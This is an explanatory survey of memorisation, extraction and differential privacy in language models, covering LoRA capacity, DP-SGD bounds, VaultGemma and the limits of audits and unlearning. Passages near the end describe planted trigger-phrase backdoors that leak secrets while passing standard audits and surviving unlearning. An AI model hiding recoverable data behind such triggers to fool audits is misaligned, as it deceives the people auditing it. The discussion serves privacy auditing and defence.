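Olmo3-7B scored highest on the tests once it had fitted almost every training token, and its scores stayed at that level with more repetition. In shorter runs of up to 6,400 steps, it did about as well when all the training solutions ended in wrong answers as when they all ended in right ones. The overfitting was harmful by the usual measure of excess risk, because the model's loss on held-out solutions rose substantially as it fitted the training set, even though the test results look like benign overfitting. Part of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers, which it did 24% of the time after one pass and 89% after 32 passes. Qwen3-4B's test accuracy peaked before the model had completely fitted the training set, then fell by more than half.

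Loss on new text and test scores can also diverge outside fine-tuning. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that when models were trained on the same text for up to 1,000 passes, their loss on new text usually began to rise long before their test scores fell. A developer who monitors only test scores may therefore keep training well after the model has begun to memorise.

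Kopiczko and colleagues measured accuracy on training tokens but did not test extraction. If a model predicted every token correctly, anyone with the prompt could get the whole solution by greedy decoding, but accuracy that rounds to 100.0% could still mean a few errors in a 10,000-token solution. *FictionalQA* tested extraction directly by fine-tuning models on invented documents mixed with ordinary web text. After enough passes, the strongest models could reproduce the last 50 tokens of every training document, while their completion rate for similar unseen documents stayed near zero.

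Even a small add-on to a model can hold a lot of private text. Developers often fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, that they can share as a separate file. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, found that adapters store 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 when they trained all of a small model's parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 10 megabytes of incompressible data.

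They also planted random eight-digit identifiers in a fine-tuning set and trained an adapter on it for three passes. Each identifier contains 26.4 bits of information. The last column converts the average number of stored bits into a rough probability that the model outputs the whole identifier when asked for it.

| Copies in the training set | Bits stored | Probability of the identifier |
|---|---|---|
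| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

The same kind of adapter stored none of these bits when trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. The model never generated any of the planted identifiers, so it was never rewarded for one. On three-digit addition, where the model often generated the right answer, reinforcement learning stored about a third as much information about the training examples as ordinary fine-tuning did.

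## What would rule out extraction, if accuracy does not?

Differential privacy can rule out extraction because it is a condition on the training method, whatever the model's accuracy. The method must involve some randomness, so that the same data can lead to different models. A method $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one example, and any set $S$ of possible models,

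$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Let $S$ be the set of models from which a given attack recovers a secret. The attack's chance of success is then at most $e^\varepsilon$ times its chance if the developer had left out the example containing the secret, plus $\delta$. This bound holds even for attackers who have the model's parameters, and for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

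Suppose one training document contains a random nine-digit number that appears nowhere else. If the model was trained without that document, an attacker with one guess has a one in a billion chance of getting the number right. Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 2$, $e^\varepsilon$ is about 7.4, so training on the document can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a billion, plus $\delta$. Carlini and colleagues trained a small network without differential privacy, and it ranked a planted nine-digit number first among all billion possibilities.

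The guarantee allows a chance of failure that depends on $\delta$, which developers usually set below $1/n$ for $n$ training examples. With 50,000 examples, $\delta$ would be below 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

No method that interpolates continuous noisy labels can satisfy differential privacy. An interpolator returns a patient's recorded blood pressure with probability 1, while a model trained without that patient returns exactly that value with probability 0. The inequality becomes $1 \le e^\varepsilon \times 0 + \delta$, which fails for every $\delta$ below 1. Ridge regression avoids the exact fit but still doesn't satisfy the definition, because it involves no randomness.

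The usual private training method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step it computes a separate gradient for every example in a batch and shortens any that exceed a fixed length. It then averages the gradients, adds Gaussian noise and updates the parameters. Shortening the gradients limits how far one example can move the parameters, and the noise hides movements of that size. Each step uses up some of the privacy budget, so longer training needs more noise to stay within it.

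### Which secrets the guarantee protects

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, work out how much protection a secret gets from how easy it is to guess. Let $\kappa$ be the attacker's best chance of guessing the secret within $m$ tries, using everything they know except a model trained on it. With $\delta = 0$, access to the trained model can raise this chance to at most

$$\min\left\{e^{\varepsilon}\kappa,\; 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\kappa)\right\}.$$

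The table applies the bound at $\varepsilon = 2$. Only final guesses count, so the attacker can query the model as often as they like before making them.

| Secret | Guesses | Chance without the secret's example | Highest chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-digit number | 1 | 1 in a billion | 7.4 in a billion |
| Nine-digit number | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.74% |
| Four-digit PIN | 1 | 0.01% | 0.074% |
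| Four-digit PIN | 1,000 | 10% | 74% |
| Yes-or-no diagnosis, equally likely | 1 | 50% | 93% |

The bound is tight because, for every row, Che and colleagues can construct a private method that reaches it. The method releases a list of candidates that contains the true secret more often than chance. This construction is artificial, and ordinary private training may leak far less, but the definition of privacy alone doesn't guarantee this.

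The same guarantee therefore protects a long random number very well and a diagnosis poorly. It also allows label memorisation. Che and colleagues prove that an example's memorisation score can be as high as $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$, which is 0.76 at $\varepsilon = 2$.

### What counts as one example

The definition protects one example at a time, and the developer decides what counts as an example. If a secret appears in $k$ examples, removing it takes $k$ steps, and the bound applies once for each step. For the nine-digit number at $\varepsilon = 2$ and one guess, five copies raise the limit on the chance of a correct guess to about 1 in 45,000, ten copies to 49% and eleven copies to 93%. These are upper limits, and the real risk may be much lower. But if each web page counts as one example, the guarantee gives no useful protection to someone whose phone number is on fifty pages.

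*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with 1 billion parameters, trained from the start with differential privacy at $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and repeated sequences count as separate units. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources. For a nine-digit number in a document used seven times, the formal limit on the chance of extraction is about 0.12%, roughly 160,000 times the limit for a single copy.

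Protecting everything about one person as a single unit would close this gap, but a developer would have to know which documents mention the same person, and web text doesn't come with that information.

### What privacy costs when rare cases matter

Feldman's long-tail theory predicts that privacy makes models less accurate. If the other examples don't help predict a singleton's label, a private model gives the right label with probability at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the chance of guessing it, plus $\delta$. With ten equally likely labels and $\varepsilon = \ln 6 \approx 1.8$, this limit is 60%, so the model must get at least 40% of the singletons wrong.

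A cap of 0.5 on every memorisation score has the same effect, so the loss is the 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy given earlier for that cap. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the 1.5-point loss would rise to about 2.7 points. Subpopulations with two or three examples also lose accuracy when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

This loss of accuracy comes from a very weak kind of privacy, which protects only the labels and allows only one prediction. Feldman also cites 2017 results by Papernot and colleagues, whose private models scored 98% on handwritten digits and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy.

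### When privacy is nearly free

A common argument holds that larger models must pay more for privacy, because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime*, prove that this is wrong for random features models, the two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer. They use squared loss, $n$ examples with $d$ input values each, and a number of parameters $p$ of at least order $n^2$. Apart from constants and logarithms, the private model's error on new cases differs from that of ordinary training by at most

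$$\frac{d}{n\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{n}{d^{3/2}}}.$$

All three terms become small when $n$ is much larger than $d$ but much smaller than $d^{3/2}$, provided $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $d/n$. These conditions don't depend on the number of parameters, $p$. A wider model needs proportionally less training time, so each parameter picks up noise of only about $d/(n\varepsilon\sqrt p)$. A prediction adds up $p$ of these noise terms with random signs, which multiplies their size by $\sqrt p$ and gives $d/(n\varepsilon)$.

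Privacy reduces accuracy so little because there are more examples than the model can use. The error of ordinary training reaches a plateau at about $d$ examples and stays there until $n$ approaches $d^{3/2}$ or beyond. The surplus makes it possible to hide each example's influence without losing accuracy.

This doesn't contradict Feldman, because the two theorems assume different data. Bombari and Mondelli's inputs all have length $\sqrt d$ and no heavy tails in any direction, so the share of inputs that point in nearly the same direction shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. Such data can't contain clusters of similar examples with a frequency near $1/n$, which cause almost all of the loss in Feldman's theorem. The theorems also use different benchmarks. Bombari and Mondelli compare private training with ordinary training of the same model, which on the plateau gains nothing from extra examples,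 while Feldman compares private training with the best any algorithm could do.

The theorem also concerns the limit of very large datasets. Bombari and Mondelli cite CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 photographs of about 3,000 values each, as being in the right range. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the three terms for CIFAR-10 add up to about 0.85 even without the constants, so the bound guarantees little. Their experiments are more encouraging. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and 50,000 handwritten digits, the accuracy of a fully trained two-layer network rose as the network grew to about 100,000 parameters, then stayed level up to about 10 million.

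For ordinary linear regression, Bombari, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates*, show that when every direction has comparable variance, the best achievable excess risk is of order

$$\frac{d}{n} + \frac{1}{\rho^2}\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)^2,$$

where $\rho$ is a privacy parameter that works like $\varepsilon$. With 100 examples per dimension and $\rho = 1$, the privacy term is only a hundredth of the first term. At $\rho = 0.1$ the two are equal. If the variances follow a power law, the privacy level also affects how quickly the risk falls as data are added.

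Private training can still fit noise, as in the image network that Ding and colleagues analyse. They show that the network needs a stronger signal under private than ordinary training, though their analysis leaves out the step that shortens the gradients.

### Language models trained with differential privacy

At its release, VaultGemma was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The table compares its percentage scores with those of two models trained without it.

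| Test | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that privately trained models perform about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older data mixture and training recipe of Gemma 2. The largest relative drop in performance is on trivia, which fits Feldman's prediction, since many of the answers are facts that few documents mention.

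To test memorisation, the researchers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. The model didn't reproduce the next 50 tokens of any passage, even when the researchers allowed differences of up to 10%. The true rate for passages chosen this way is therefore probably below 3 in a million. However, the ordinary models also do well on this test. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports memorisation rates below 0.1%. The formal guarantee therefore tells us more than the test does about a secret that occurs in only one sequence.

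Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how differentially private training affects factual accuracy. They gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles, had them write the articles, and used another language model to check each claim against the real article. For science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims on average, compared with 50.3% for a Gemma 2 model that used the same data mixture but had twice as many parameters. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before those articles existed.

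They also fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 newer articles. On AI topics it couldn't have seen before, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score from 32.9% to 37.7%, but private fine-tuning at $\varepsilon = 8$ left it at 31.6%. On the science articles, the private models often got fewer facts right even though their average loss on the text was lower.

In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without differential privacy, it learned facts that occurred once in each of 15 passes. At $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, it failed to learn even facts that occurred 60 times per pass, 900 times in all. The exact threshold probably depends on the small scale of the experiment, since larger batches dilute the noise, and VaultGemma did learn some facts at $\varepsilon = 2$. But DP-SGD can't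 distinguish a rare fact about chemistry from a private phone number, so protecting the phone number also makes the chemistry fact harder to learn.

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. If the original model memorised a phone number during ordinary pretraining, adding noise later doesn't remove it.

### What audits can miss

Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and a similar-sized Qwen model to compare the formal bounds with measured leaks. Under private training, with $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 16 and up to eight copies of each planted text, they found no measurable memorisation and extracted nothing. In many of these settings the bound permitted almost complete memorisation, so private training can leak much less than its guarantee allows.

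Even a successful extraction may not show that a privacy guarantee has failed, because the secret may have been guessable. Che and colleagues calculate that at $\varepsilon = 4$, a planted secret needs at least 9.1 bits of unpredictability to keep the risk from one guess below 10%. Guessing from the predictions of the original model, which had not been trained on the secrets, was right 32% of the time for secrets below that level and never for the 39 above it. Auditors should plant long random strings for this reason.

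Auditors can also make the opposite error and pass a model that leaks. Che and colleagues planted training documents in which an unusual trigger phrase came just before a secret. After ordinary fine-tuning, prompting with the trigger produced the secret at least 98% of the time, but prompting with the opening words of the secret's own document never did. An auditor who ran only the split-passage test would therefore have missed the leak.

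At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best of the common membership tests detected 8% to 23% of secrets one or two tokens long and 94% to 98% of those 16 tokens long. A stronger attack that trains reference models detected all of them. But it did no better than guessing when the researchers left the model unchanged and had the serving software look up the secret whenever someone typed the trigger.

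A secret can also be memorised without being extractable. In another test, Che and colleagues trained a model to treat 256 continuations, including the secret, as about equally likely. A loss-based test separated the secret from unseen text perfectly, but an attacker with 16 guesses recovered it in 1 of 16 trials, the rate expected by chance.

These examples required someone to deliberately arrange the training data or the serving software. Che and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever produces the second kind by itself. Their examples matter most when a developer has a reason to pass an audit while keeping the data recoverable.

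### Measures without a guarantee

Deduplication reduces how many times a model trains on the same text. When Che and colleagues fine-tuned without privacy protection, the average memorisation score was 0.552 for texts with eight copies, 0.178 for four, 0.035 for two and 0.007 for one. Removing seven of eight copies could therefore eliminate nearly all measured memorisation. It would also strengthen a formal privacy guarantee, which weakens with every copy.

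But deduplication doesn't help with text that appears only once, and software that looks for exact copies leaves near-copies in place. It may also leave a phone number that appears on fifty differently worded pages. A larger corpus makes each text a smaller share of the training data, which reduced memorisation in the Hubble experiments. Neither measure rules out extraction of a particular text.

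Output filters block text that matches the training data but leave the model's parameters unchanged. A filter that catches only exact matches can miss most of what a model has memorised. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found approximate memorisation about 24 times as often as exact memorisation, on average. Even a better filter would protect only the service that runs it, since anyone with the parameters can generate text without it.

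El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, instead change the model after training. They insert a new layer just before the part of the model that predicts tokens, and train only that layer. The layer compresses the model's internal representation, with noise added during the layer's training. This is meant to keep the general meaning but lose the detail needed to recite a passage. For Llama 3.1 8B, the layer has 251 million parameters. They report that it substantially reduced extraction from four books while the model stayed competitive on standard tests. However, the original parameters don't change, so someone who has the modified model can remove the layer and get the original back.

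Unlearning methods do alter the original parameters, but the same text can remain extractable in other ways. Che and colleagues planted one secret behind a trigger phrase and another in an ordinary document, then ran two unlearning methods until a standard check indicated that the model had forgotten both. Extraction of the ordinary secret fell from 92% to between 2% and 4% in Pythia, and from 83% to between 8% and 12% in Qwen. The trigger still produced the other secret every time in three of the four runs, and 81% of the time in the fourth. Unlearning methods also train on text the model should keep, to preserve its general ability, and here that text still included the documents with the trigger.
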